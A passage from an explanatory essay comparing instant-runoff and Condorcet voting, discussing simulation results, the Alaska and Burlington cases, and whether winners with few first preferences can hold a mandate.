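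This weakens the case for Condorcet voting as a cure for polarization, though how much depends on why voters leave blanks. When the simulated voters left blanks at random instead of by distance, the gap generally shrank less. McCune and colleagues also concede that a far-left voter might rank a moderate conservative to keep a more extreme one out. Voters might rank more candidates under a Condorcet method, or fewer if candidates told them that a second preference could hurt their favourite. Palin asked her supporters in Alaska to rank only her, and 36 per cent did so.

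In one set of simulated Michigan elections, instant runoff and the Condorcet method chose different winners roughly 35 per cent of the time, even though their winners were, on average, about equally far from the middle voter. Instant runoff more often elected someone in the middle or somewhat to the left, while the Condorcet method more often elected someone somewhat to the right.

The gap between 35 per cent and the 1.1 per cent in real elections gives Foley and Maskin some support, because it shows that the rate of disagreement depends heavily on who the candidates are. But it doesn't show that their prediction is right, because real candidates choose whether to run, usually with a party's backing, whereas McCune and colleagues picked theirs at random. No candidate in the simulations stayed out for fear of coming third or entered because the rule had changed, so the study can't test the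 argument about entry.

### Whether mandates matter in practice

Besides a principle, the mandate view includes a prediction that voters won't accept a winner with few first preferences, or that such a winner can't govern effectively. If either part of this prediction is correct, even someone who finds head-to-head majorities more convincing in theory has a practical reason to prefer instant runoff.

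With three candidates, whenever a Condorcet winner differs from the instant-runoff winner, the Condorcet winner has the fewest first preferences. McCune and colleagues suggest that if a Condorcet method elected such a candidate, the public might think the "candidate with the fewest votes" had won. Early elections under the method could face a backlash, they suggest, although people might get used to the idea. This is a conjecture, and their simulations don't model how voters react.

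The mandate view is hard to test with existing elections. Its supporters worry about winners who had the fewest first-choice votes of three candidates, but plurality, the two-round system and instant runoff never elect such a candidate, except perhaps after a tie. Condorcet methods can, but governments have rarely used them for public elections. There is therefore no direct evidence on how such winners would govern or whether their opponents would accept them.

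The careers of other winners give only weak evidence. Peltola won the special election of August 2022 although voters preferred Begich to her, and she faced the same two Republicans and a minor candidate that November. Graham-Squire and McCune found that she was then the Condorcet winner and beat Palin by a wider margin, probably because turnout was higher. Winning in August when Begich was the Condorcet winner had not obviously hurt her with voters. Burlington, however, repealed the system a year after Kiss won. With only two cases and opposite outcomes, we can't tell what the lack of a head-to-head majority contributed to either.

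A low winning share doesn't reliably lead to the repeal of a voting system either. San Francisco was still using instant runoff in 2022, 12 years after electing a supervisor with 24.3 per cent of all ballots, while Burlington repealed it after electing a mayor with nearly 49 per cent. Perhaps voters care less about the final share than about whether the result surprised them, or whether their own side lost. Testing this would take surveys that ask people about particular kinds of winner while holding the winner's party constant.

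Alaskans adopted their system by ballot measure in 2020 and narrowly rejected its repeal in 2024. Opponents then put another repeal measure on the ballot for November 2026. Both repeal measures called for a return to party primaries and plurality voting rather than a Condorcet method.

Votes on repeal therefore can't show which sense of majority Alaskans hold. A voter could want to keep instant runoff because it elects Condorcet winners more reliably than plurality does, or because it eliminates candidates with few committed supporters. Some voters may just have liked the nonpartisan primary, which was part of the same question, or disliked filling in a ranked ballot.
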